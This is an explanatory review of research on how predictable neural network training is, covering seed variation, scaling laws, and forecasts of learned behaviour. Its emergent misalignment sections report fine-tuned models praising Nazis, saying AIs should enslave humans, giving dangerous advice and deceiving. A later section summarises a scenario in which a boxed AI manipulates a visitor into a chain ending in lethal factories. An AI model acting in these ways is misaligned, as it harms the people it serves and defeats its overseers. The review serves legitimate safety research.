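| Study | Network | Step size | Growth of a small difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danovski and colleagues | 83 parameters, irises | 0.01 | Slow and uneven, not exponential |
| Danovski and colleagues | 83 parameters, irises | 1 | Exponential at first, exponent about 0.33 |
| Jiménez-González and colleagues | About 51,000 parameters, digits | 10 | Exponential for about 30 steps, exponent about 0.68 |
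| Kwok and colleagues | ResNet-20, about a million parameters, photographs | Rises to 0.1, then falls | Large by the end, not exponential |

The step sizes in the table are not directly comparable between networks, because a step that is small for one network may be large for another whose loss curves more sharply. It is more informative to compare each network's sharpness with the limit of 2/η, where η is the step size. In the digit network, the sharpness approached this limit at step sizes of 7.5 and 10, so training ended at the edge of stability.

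The results may also differ because of what the researchers measured and when. A burst of exponential growth lasting 30 steps would take up about 0.1% of ResNet-20's training and be easy to miss on a curve of the whole run. Kwok and colleagues report that their curves looked nearly the same for perturbations of very different sizes. If growth had been exponential throughout, a perturbation a thousand times smaller would have produced a difference a thousand times smaller at every point. The similar curves could reflect a very short exponential phase that had already ended, or some other mechanism, and the researchers say that more work is needed to find out which. The barrier is also a poor test of exponential growth, because it measures loss and has no reason to grow in proportion to distance.

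The experiments that found positive exponents used all the data at every step and a constant step size, unlike most training of large models. They also come from one research group. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) showed that, in the same digit network, the exponential separation is still visible when the whole network is reduced to a single number at each step. This supports the method of analysis but is not an independent test on another kind of network.

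However, the digit network reached 90% accuracy in the fewest steps at a large step size, about 7.5, close to the size at which nearly every starting point showed exponential growth. With much larger steps, it learned nothing useful.

Early training in all these networks is sensitive to initial conditions. The digit network is chaotic only during a temporary phase, which Jiménez-González and colleagues call transient chaos. A successful training run settles down, whereas Lorenz's fluid keeps stretching and folding differences forever. "Chaotic" is an even looser description of ResNet-20, because nobody has shown exponential growth of differences there. Farid's small transformer was at most weakly chaotic.

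In these experiments, training was most sensitive to small changes at the beginning. When Danovski and colleagues perturbed their network after 4,000 small steps, the distance between the perturbed and original versions mostly stayed the same or shrank slowly, though it sometimes grew. A chance event early in training can determine which valley a run enters, but the outcome is much easier to forecast once the run has entered it. If training stayed chaotic to the end, even a nearly finished run would be unpredictable.

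### Whether different weights mean different behaviour

The two copies might differ only in the order of their hidden units, which would not affect what they compute. To check, Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers did not fall. The same method lowers barriers somewhat between networks with different starting points, so it would probably have worked here if reordering had been the explanation. A better method might still find a match.

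The researchers also compared the copies' internal responses to the same images. Earlier and larger perturbations made these responses less alike. Averaging the predictions of two copies gave higher accuracy when the pair was less alike, which suggests that the copies made different mistakes. This pattern did not hold for one type of transformer. The copies' average accuracy still stayed between 88% and 90% across all the training set-ups.

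### The representation lottery

Differences of this kind may matter more when a network has to learn something new. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this in an artificial world of 5,175 cities, divided into the Americas and everywhere else. They trained a small transformer on statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city by a code and never gave its coordinates, so the network had to infer the map.

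They pretrained 278 such networks with different seeds, then fine-tuned each on a new task. Given four cities, the network had to state the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed cities from both regions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

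The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but the best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 runs, which Yang and Park placed in their top two tiers, reached 0.30. Of the 278 runs, 216 scored at or below 0.205, a threshold set just above the best score of networks never trained on the two groups of cities together.

Pretraining loss did little to identify the good runs. Only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were in the top two tiers, and a random choice of 27 would have included one or two on average. Loss was somewhat informative across the whole set, with a correlation of −0.41, but not enough to identify the best run. Accuracy on questions like those in the fine-tuning data did not identify the good runs either, because most networks did well on those questions, with a median accuracy of 0.89.

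To check whether small differences in loss explained the result, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each one's loss first reached 0.960, give or take 0.005. Accuracy on the mixed questions still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. It correlated strongly (0.84) with the accuracy each run had reached after full pretraining, so most of the ranking was already in place when the loss reached 0.960.

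The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. In a random sample of 43 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in the outcome. A smaller test gave 89.9%, but the researchers had picked its networks from every tier, which tends to raise the figure.

Neither the starting parameters alone nor the order of the data alone explained why some runs scored well. Yang and Park took the starting parameters and data orders from ten runs and pretrained a network with each of the 90 new combinations. A run's original score had almost no correlation with how well its starting parameters did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting parameters (0.02). The two best new combinations each scored higher than both of the runs they came from. They pretrained each combination only once,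 so individual scores are uncertain.

### What the good runs had in common

Yang and Park suspected that the good runs had formed a better internal map of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, they gave networks the true coordinates internally, and accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city still had a consistent label but was in the wrong place, accuracy stayed at 0.17.

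They then trained two poor networks to imitate a good network's internal activity on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this imitation training during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor networks to imitate the good network's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07, even though the outputs were already similar and became more so. Two networks can therefore produce similar outputs but differ greatly in what they learn from the same later training.

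Good runs can be partly predicted before fine-tuning. A simple statistical readout of the networks' internal activity at that stage ranked 7 of the 15 good runs in its top tenth, far better than pretraining loss did. Yang and Park found no property of the internal map that reliably predicts a good run.

These results do not show that pretraining was chaotic. A new seed replaces every starting parameter and reshuffles all the data, a far larger change than altering one weight. A non-chaotic process could also give different results from such different starting points, just as a ball released on different hillsides may roll into different valleys.

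The main experiment is also synthetic, with a six-layer network and a task whose answer depends directly on a map. To check real language models as well, Yang and Park used Pythia, an open family with ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They taught the models invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then asked the models which country a person lives in, using only people about whom the models had never seen that question. Accuracy varied from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones.

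Training models to imitate a stronger model's internal activity also worked here. It raised the score of the worst of the smaller models from 0.222 to 0.403, while a control that kept the model close to its own original activity in the same layer reached 0.256. Among the larger models, imitation beat this control in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and setting that used deep layers, but it had little advantage in layers further from the output.

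Yang and Park claim to have reproduced only this transfer in Pythia, not the sevenfold spread. The best Pythia model scored less than twice as high as the worst. That comparison included only ten runs at each size, each fine-tuned once. Which seed is lucky may also depend on the fine-tuning method. One of the two larger models that served as examples for the others scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range. It was among the best only when the researchers limited how fast its internal activity could change.

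### Safety scores and cognitive biases

For larger language models, repeating fine-tuning takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on harmless questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. They gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled, so a higher score is worse.

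In the most extreme case, a model with a billion parameters scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. That is enough to change a verdict based on only one of the two. The models also chose their words partly at random during this test, so the seed was not the only cause. If each answer independently had a 78% chance of being harmful, five scores would span between four and five percentage points on average by chance alone. The nine-point gap is larger, but it was also the largest of many that the researchers could have picked.

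The direction of the effect was much more consistent. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially for both models on both datasets. When the researchers replaced the human-written answers with ones the smaller model generated itself, the score rose much less. The content of the data therefore mattered more than the seed. A developer could have predicted from earlier studies that safety would get worse, but not by exactly how much.

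Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For example, a model with anchoring bias gives a higher figure for a budget allocation if it is first asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and T5 with 11 billion, using three random seeds. They also swapped the two models' fine-tuning data.

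Bias scores varied little between seeds, though slightly more than scores for abilities such as factual knowledge. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. This fits Yang and Park's finding that pretraining affects the outcome more than the fine-tuning seed does. It does not show that the pretraining seed affects biases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in their pretraining data.

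### The case that variation is small or harmless

Much of the variation that developers see between runs may come from testing on a limited sample, as Keller Jordan argued for image classifiers in *On the variance of neural network training with respect to test sets and distributions* (2024). Suppose every run has a 6% chance of error on each of 10,000 test images, independently of the other images. The runs are equally good, but their scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.24 percentage points. Jordan found that the errors of standard classifiers were close to independent, and that runs differed much less in their accuracy on new images of the same kind than their test scores suggested. A developer who trains many such networks and keeps the one with the highest score is mostly selecting for luck, as in regressional Goodhart.

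This is good evidence that variation in average accuracy is often harmless on familiar data. It is weaker evidence about individual images, where two equally accurate networks may still disagree. Yang and Park also cite Jordan's work for the point that runs with nearly identical performance on familiar data can behave very differently on unfamiliar data. Similarly, the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained varied much more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones.

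Variation would also be harmless if training erased the effect of the starting parameters on a network's behaviour. The evidence for this is mixed. Moschella's finding that separately trained networks develop much the same internal coordinates supports it. Yang and Park's grid of combinations partly supports it, since starting parameters that did well with one order of the data had no general advantage with others. But the combination of the two still mattered a great deal, so training had not erased the effect of the starting parameters. Kwok and colleagues' copies, which began identical except for one weight, did not converge on the same solution either.

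None of these experiments repeated the pretraining of a model with more than 410 million parameters. For models with billions of parameters, they varied only the fine-tuning and not the pretraining, which was the stage at which the seed mattered most in Yang and Park's artificial world.

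## Whether learned behaviour can be forecast from the objective and the data

Even if the same training always gave the same system, developers would still want to know what that system will do before they pay to train it. OpenAI's goblins surprised the company, so evidently nobody there had predicted them, but that doesn't show that nobody could have. To show that such behaviour can't be predicted, someone would have to try good forecasting methods on many cases and find that they kept failing. Researchers have begun to run such tests, and the results depend heavily on what they try to forecast.

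### Scaling laws for loss

Forecasts work best for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A loss of 2.3 means p is typically about e^(−2.3), or 10%.

Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models, more data and more computation. Researchers call the formula for such a curve a scaling law. A simple version is

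L(C) = E + A/C^α,

where C is the amount of computation and E is the loss that would remain however much computation a developer used. Researchers estimate E and the constants A and α from small training runs.

Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.20 and the next by 0.16, four-fifths as much. If the law holds, each further tenfold increase will lower the loss by four-fifths of the previous drop. The loss should be about 2.21 at 1,000 units and 2.11 at 10,000. (Here E is 1.7, A is 1 and α is about 0.097.) A developer could make this forecast before starting a run 100 times larger than any so far.

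But loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and models with nearly the same loss can behave differently, as Yang and Park's networks did after fine-tuning.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" on tasks where small models score close to zero or no better than chance, but scores rise sharply once models reach a certain size. Such a jump would not be predictable from a smooth loss curve.

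Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that how researchers score the tasks can create the jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets credit only if every step is right, and each tenfold increase in computation halves the chance of a mistake on any one step.

| Computation | Loss | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 60% | 0.6% |
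| 10 | 2.50 | 80% | 11% |
| 100 | 2.34 | 90% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 2.21 | 95% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 2.11 | 97.5% | 78% |

On a test of 100 such problems, the smallest model would solve fewer than one on average, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether. Someone who measured single steps could have forecast the rise in the last column.

This accounts for some of the jumps but not all. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity without removing it. Larger models do worse on some tasks, and on others performance falls before it rises as models grow. Knowing in advance which steps to measure also helps, but this is easier for arithmetic than for most work people want done.

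*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from earlier projects and found that, more often than not, performance on individual tasks did not follow a predictable law, even when the training and validation data stayed the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. A law that held in one experimental set-up could fail in another. Better measurement might overcome some of these problems, according to the 2025 paper.

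*Small-Scale Experiments* also cites a more hopeful result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across model sizes and designs, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. This is compatible with irregular scaling, since two models with equal loss may score the same on a task even though nobody can extrapolate how the score will change as the loss falls further.

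Developers can also forecast the result of fine-tuning by starting it and stopping early. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined a description of the dataset with measurements from a short trial run. Across more than 1,300 runs, this predicted final performance better than extrapolating from the early results alone. All the runs used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the test does not show how well the method would work on other models.

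### Emergent misalignment

These methods forecast how well a model will do a task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the research organisation Truthful AI found that fine-tuning a model on one task could also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on these examples.

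The models learned to write insecure code, as intended. They also praised Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose those eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is the better estimate of how often the behaviour occurs but still far above the original model's rate.

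The effect also varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1.

Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself.
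- The effect also disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The code was the same, but the assistant no longer seemed to be deceiving anyone.
- Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code.

Before publishing, the researchers also tested whether colleagues could have predicted the results. They mixed their results into a long list of other plausible ones and asked AI safety researchers how surprising each would be. In a statement quoted by Boing Boing (2025), the researchers say that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

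Respondents did not know which results were real, which reduces the hindsight bias that Lehman and colleagues warned about. The survey is good evidence that experts did not expect emergent misalignment. But respondents relied on intuition, so the survey is weak evidence that a better forecasting method would also have failed.

### How far the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They compared how copies of each model trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code completed 240 neutral sentences. When a sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they had trusted, a copy trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while one trained on insecure code described a murder.

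Only two of the 12 models showed the effect with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it with only one seed. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the effect was stronger in larger ones, with a correlation of 0.67.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, however, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relation between the effect and model size. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. The average was 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter model, 0.306 for a 70-billion one and 0.001 for a 27-billion one.

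These results may conflict less than they seem. None of the eight models was larger than 70 billion parameters, and most of the datasets contained something other than insecure code. On insecure code alone, the eight models gave essentially no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, as one would expect from Schreiber and Goldstein's results. Other data can have a stronger effect. Models fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice have given malicious answers 40% of the time.

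The fine-tuning method may also matter. Domingues and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the model that scored 0.001, LoRA affected only some of the components that pass information between words, which they suggest may explain the result. The model that scored 0.565 also became less capable, which may account for part of its score.

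*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes induced misalignment as more brittle than earlier work implied. Training could produce it, but seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected the outcome. Forecasting the outcome would therefore require knowing much more than the topic of the data.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases, developers could have avoided misalignment by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the task. They would have to test for misalignment during training, so this method catches the problem early but doesn't predict it from the data.

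### The persona explanation

Evans's preferred explanation, given in an interview with Qureshi (2026), is that a language model learns about many kinds of character from human text, and a chatbot plays one of them, the helpful assistant. That text rarely includes someone who secretly supplies dangerous code but is otherwise honest and kind. A generally malicious character also fits the new examples and is much more familiar to the model, so fine-tuning changes the chatbot's whole character.

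*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning on bad examples. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never had the fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation that the directions affect misalignment.

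*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, form early in pretraining and still influence the finished model. Pretraining a model to behave better may not prevent later misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that behaved better because of their pretraining data still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples.

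Evans says that his team doesn't have a full explanation. Neural networks can learn very specific behaviours, so it isn't obvious why they don't learn only to write bad code. Some other researchers think that the fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, while others think that the broad solution is easier for gradient descent to reach than the narrow one. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have supported each account with different models and data, which makes it hard to test them against each other.

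The persona explanation helps predict new cases. If fine-tuning makes a model adopt a character that fits the data, then harmless data that fits a bad character should also make the model behave badly. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a favourite composer. Together the facts identified Hitler, but no single one did, so a filter that judged each example separately would have passed all 90. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the data contained no politics.

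The explanation is much less helpful for predicting when the new character will appear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip.

They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. On some questions, adding more insecure code made misaligned answers less frequent.

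These results also qualify one of the original comparisons, because GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for a security class did show misalignment when the questions resembled the training examples. A forecaster relying on the original result would have judged that data harmless.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found another effect that inspecting the data would not reveal, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they removed any numbers associated with owls and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, the student came to prefer owls too.

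The effect was strongest when the teacher and student came from the same original model. A short calculation suggests why. Let θ be the original parameters and θ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is a small change. On any given inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how each output responds to each parameter. If the student starts at θ and gradient descent reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

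ηJᵀJΔ.

The component of this step in the direction of Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different parameters.

This helps explain the effect, but it doesn't predict which traits will pass to the student or how strongly. In practice, the student also learns from sampled numbers rather than the teacher's exact outputs.

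*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to the fine-tuning method. It focuses on open models because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, although Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. Evans says similar effects occur in very small neural networks. If the fine-tuning method determines whether a trait passes on, forecasters would need to know it as well as the data and the models.

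### Forecasts made before fine-tuning

Since 2025, researchers have tried to forecast how training will change a model's behaviour. One approach uses persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced that year. The vector for sycophancy, for example, is the average difference between a model's internal activity on sycophantic answers and on ordinary ones. Researchers can make the model more or less sycophantic by strengthening or weakening its activity along this vector. They can also measure how far a dataset's answers lie along the vector, which gives some indication of how training on them will change the model.

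*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a related method. It averages a model's internal activity over the candidate data, adds that average to the model's activity before any fine-tuning, and measures how the answers change. In one test, the data carried a hidden preference for pandas, which keyword searches and comparisons of meaning completely missed. The method predicted that 23.2% of a Qwen model's answers would show the preference, and after fine-tuning 63.4% did. The predicted direction was right, but the actual rate was nearly three times the forecast.

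Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Alignment Forecasting*, with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. In each case, the forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would significantly increase the failure. The test cases involved the five most capable models and datasets that the forecaster had not seen.

Their best forecaster combined four pieces of information:

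1. how often this kind of failure had appeared after fine-tuning other models;
2. how consistently the dataset pushed towards it, as judged by a language model that inspected the data;
3. how strongly the dataset pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind;
4. how often the model already behaved this way.

Given one case in which the failure appeared and one in which it did not, this simple statistical forecaster gives the higher probability to the case with the failure about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Language models were again less accurate. Leading models that simply read the information and gave a probability scored between 48% and 65%, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

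The improvement is smaller if we look at the probabilities themselves. Their average squared error was 0.134. Failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so predicting 22% for every case would have given an error of about 0.172. The four pieces of information reduced that error by only about a fifth, and adding training cases beyond about a thousand hardly helped.

Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, models usually did better on such questions, but it was unclear whether they also did better in longer conversations.

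### Forecasts from other models and other tests

A developer can often forecast a model's learned behaviour better by training a different model first. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They trained three models to show more of one trait and measured how all the other traits changed. They then compared several ways of predicting the changes caused by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.

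| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the observed changes |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | About 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Assuming that if A changes B, B changes A equally | 0.18 |

Some of the changes would have been hard to guess. Training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim that it was sentient often made it seek more power. The results also depended on the training method, as changes after reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42 with those after supervised fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation "remains hard to predict".

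The forecast becomes more accurate once developers have fine-tuned the model itself and tested it on the subject of the training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. The two rates were related by

z(other subject) ≈ α + β z(training subject).

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Suppose α is −0.8 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe advice on home repairs about 21% of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical advice were 84%, its rate for home repairs would be about 42%, and if the medical rate were 98%, the home repair rate would be about 66%.

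For each pair of subjects, results from different models and training settings fell near the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues used four models to predict the fifth, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. There were exceptions, such as one pair of subjects for which one model had a slope of 0.16 and the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

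The slope also depended on which part of the network the researchers trained. Updating only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects more than the usual ways of restraining training did, but it made little difference to sycophancy, which still spread almost completely. A developer could therefore sometimes forecast the size of an unwanted change and also choose a training method that makes it smaller.

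### How much detail is possible, and how early

Before a large pretraining run starts, developers can forecast its loss and its scores on some tasks, though they have to check each task separately. For fine-tuning, they can estimate from the data whether a particular kind of misbehaviour is likely to increase. They usually cannot reliably estimate how often it will occur until they have trained the model and tested it on at least one subject.

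Someone who correctly forecasts how often a fine-tuned model will give misaligned answers could still be wrong about whether it will lie. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions at the same rate. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight kinds of misbehaviour had increased noticeably more in one model than in the other (a difference of over 0.20 on their scale). The largest difference was most often in deception.

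In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions would produce harmful answers. A model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in its answers' scores afterwards. But they had to fit the prediction to scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer could not use it in this form before training.

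These forecasts also require someone to name the behaviour first. Chen and colleagues' forecaster could estimate the risk of sycophancy because sycophancy was on its list, but a list of known failures would probably not have included the goblin behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour, listed or not, but have not tested this. Their results also cover only supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, whereas the goblin behaviour came from reinforcement learning.

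The experts' surprise in 2025 therefore made such effects seem less predictable than they are, since simple methods already predict them better than expert intuition or leading language models do. Several methods have now been tried for predicting the exact size of a change, and they still often get it wrong, which is better evidence of unpredictability than the experts' surprise. There are hardly any systematic forecasts of the conditions that trigger a behaviour, or of behaviours nobody has named, so it is too early to say that these cannot be predicted.

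## Whether chaos in the world limits the agent, its designers or both

Even if developers knew exactly what a trained system would do in every situation, they would still have to predict which situations it would face. That is hard because those situations depend partly on how the world responds to the system's actions, and parts of the world are chaotic. Chaos also makes the world harder for the system to predict, and some writers conclude that this limits what even a very capable AI could do.

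### A ceiling on prediction

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that no intelligence ever knows the present exactly. Instruments have limited precision, computers round their results, and outside forces disturb the system being predicted. Better engineering can reduce some of these errors, but heat and quantum effects always leave some error. In a chaotic system the remaining error grows exponentially, so there is a limit to how well any intelligence can do a task that depends on a long enough forecast.

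In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that moves without friction between three round disks and bounces off them perfectly. The disks have a radius of 2 cm and stand in a triangle, separated by gaps of 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball between them for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls travelling along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. In a head-on collision the angles differ by d/R, and reflection doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap, the balls are at least

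(2L/R) d = 5d

apart. A glancing collision separates them even more. The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with each collision. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 collisions. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk could miss it altogether.

| Precision of the first shot | Collisions until the uncertainty exceeds a disk's radius |
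|---|---|
| One millimetre | 2 |
| One thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Heninger says that nobody could aim more precisely than an atom's width, because the uncertainty principle makes an object's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. This overstates the quantum limit for a heavy steel ball, which is far smaller than an atom's width. But even a ten-million-fold improvement in precision would add only about ten collisions, so the ceiling would remain.

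AI Impacts, the research group that published both essays, also considers which arguments about AI the ceiling affects. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story where an AI confined to a box makes one remark to a visitor. The remark alters the visitor's tone of voice in a later conversation, and a long chain of events ends with factories that can kill everyone. Chaos would defeat such a plan because some link in the chain would depend on something unpredictable. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on a plan like this.

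Chaos may also limit how well an AI could manipulate someone by simulating their brain. According to AI Impacts, chaotic activity in neurons typically makes detailed predictions useless in less than a second. However, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable "clearly false", since we can predict some of it long in advance. Persuasion also doesn't require simulating a brain, since salespeople persuade customers without doing so.

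### How far ahead people can forecast the weather

Weather is the standard example of a real prediction horizon, and AI Impacts puts the limit at about ten days. Meteorologists commonly call a forecast skilful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. By this standard, a neural network trained by Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, was skilful for 9.1 days at forecasting a measure of the pressure pattern about five kilometres above the ground.

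Better measurements might extend how far ahead weather can be forecast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 estimate that errors double every five days. It also cites a 2019 study that found that reducing the current error in starting measurements tenfold would extend skilful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Averages over many forecasts can remain useful for about 23 days.

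Vonich and Hakim then tested how far ahead a single forecast could stay accurate with the best possible starting state. They made forecasts for 2020 with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and used gradient descent to adjust each starting state so that the forecast better matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual measurement error. Across 732 starting times, they reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of 61, fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed skilful for 27.5 days.

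Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing what the weather would do. Vonich and Hakim argue that the forecasts still prove that suitable starting states exist, and that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather patterns. But part of the improvement came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. The adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62%, but reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%.

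Machine-learning models may also be less sensitive to small errors than the atmosphere is. In detailed physical simulations, tiny errors grow quickly at the scale of individual storms and then spread to larger scales. The smaller the error, the faster it grows at first, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast horizon by less. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that machine-learning models lack this rapid early growth, although they are still chaotic. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast movements of the air, and argue that this omission helps the models forecast large patterns accurately.

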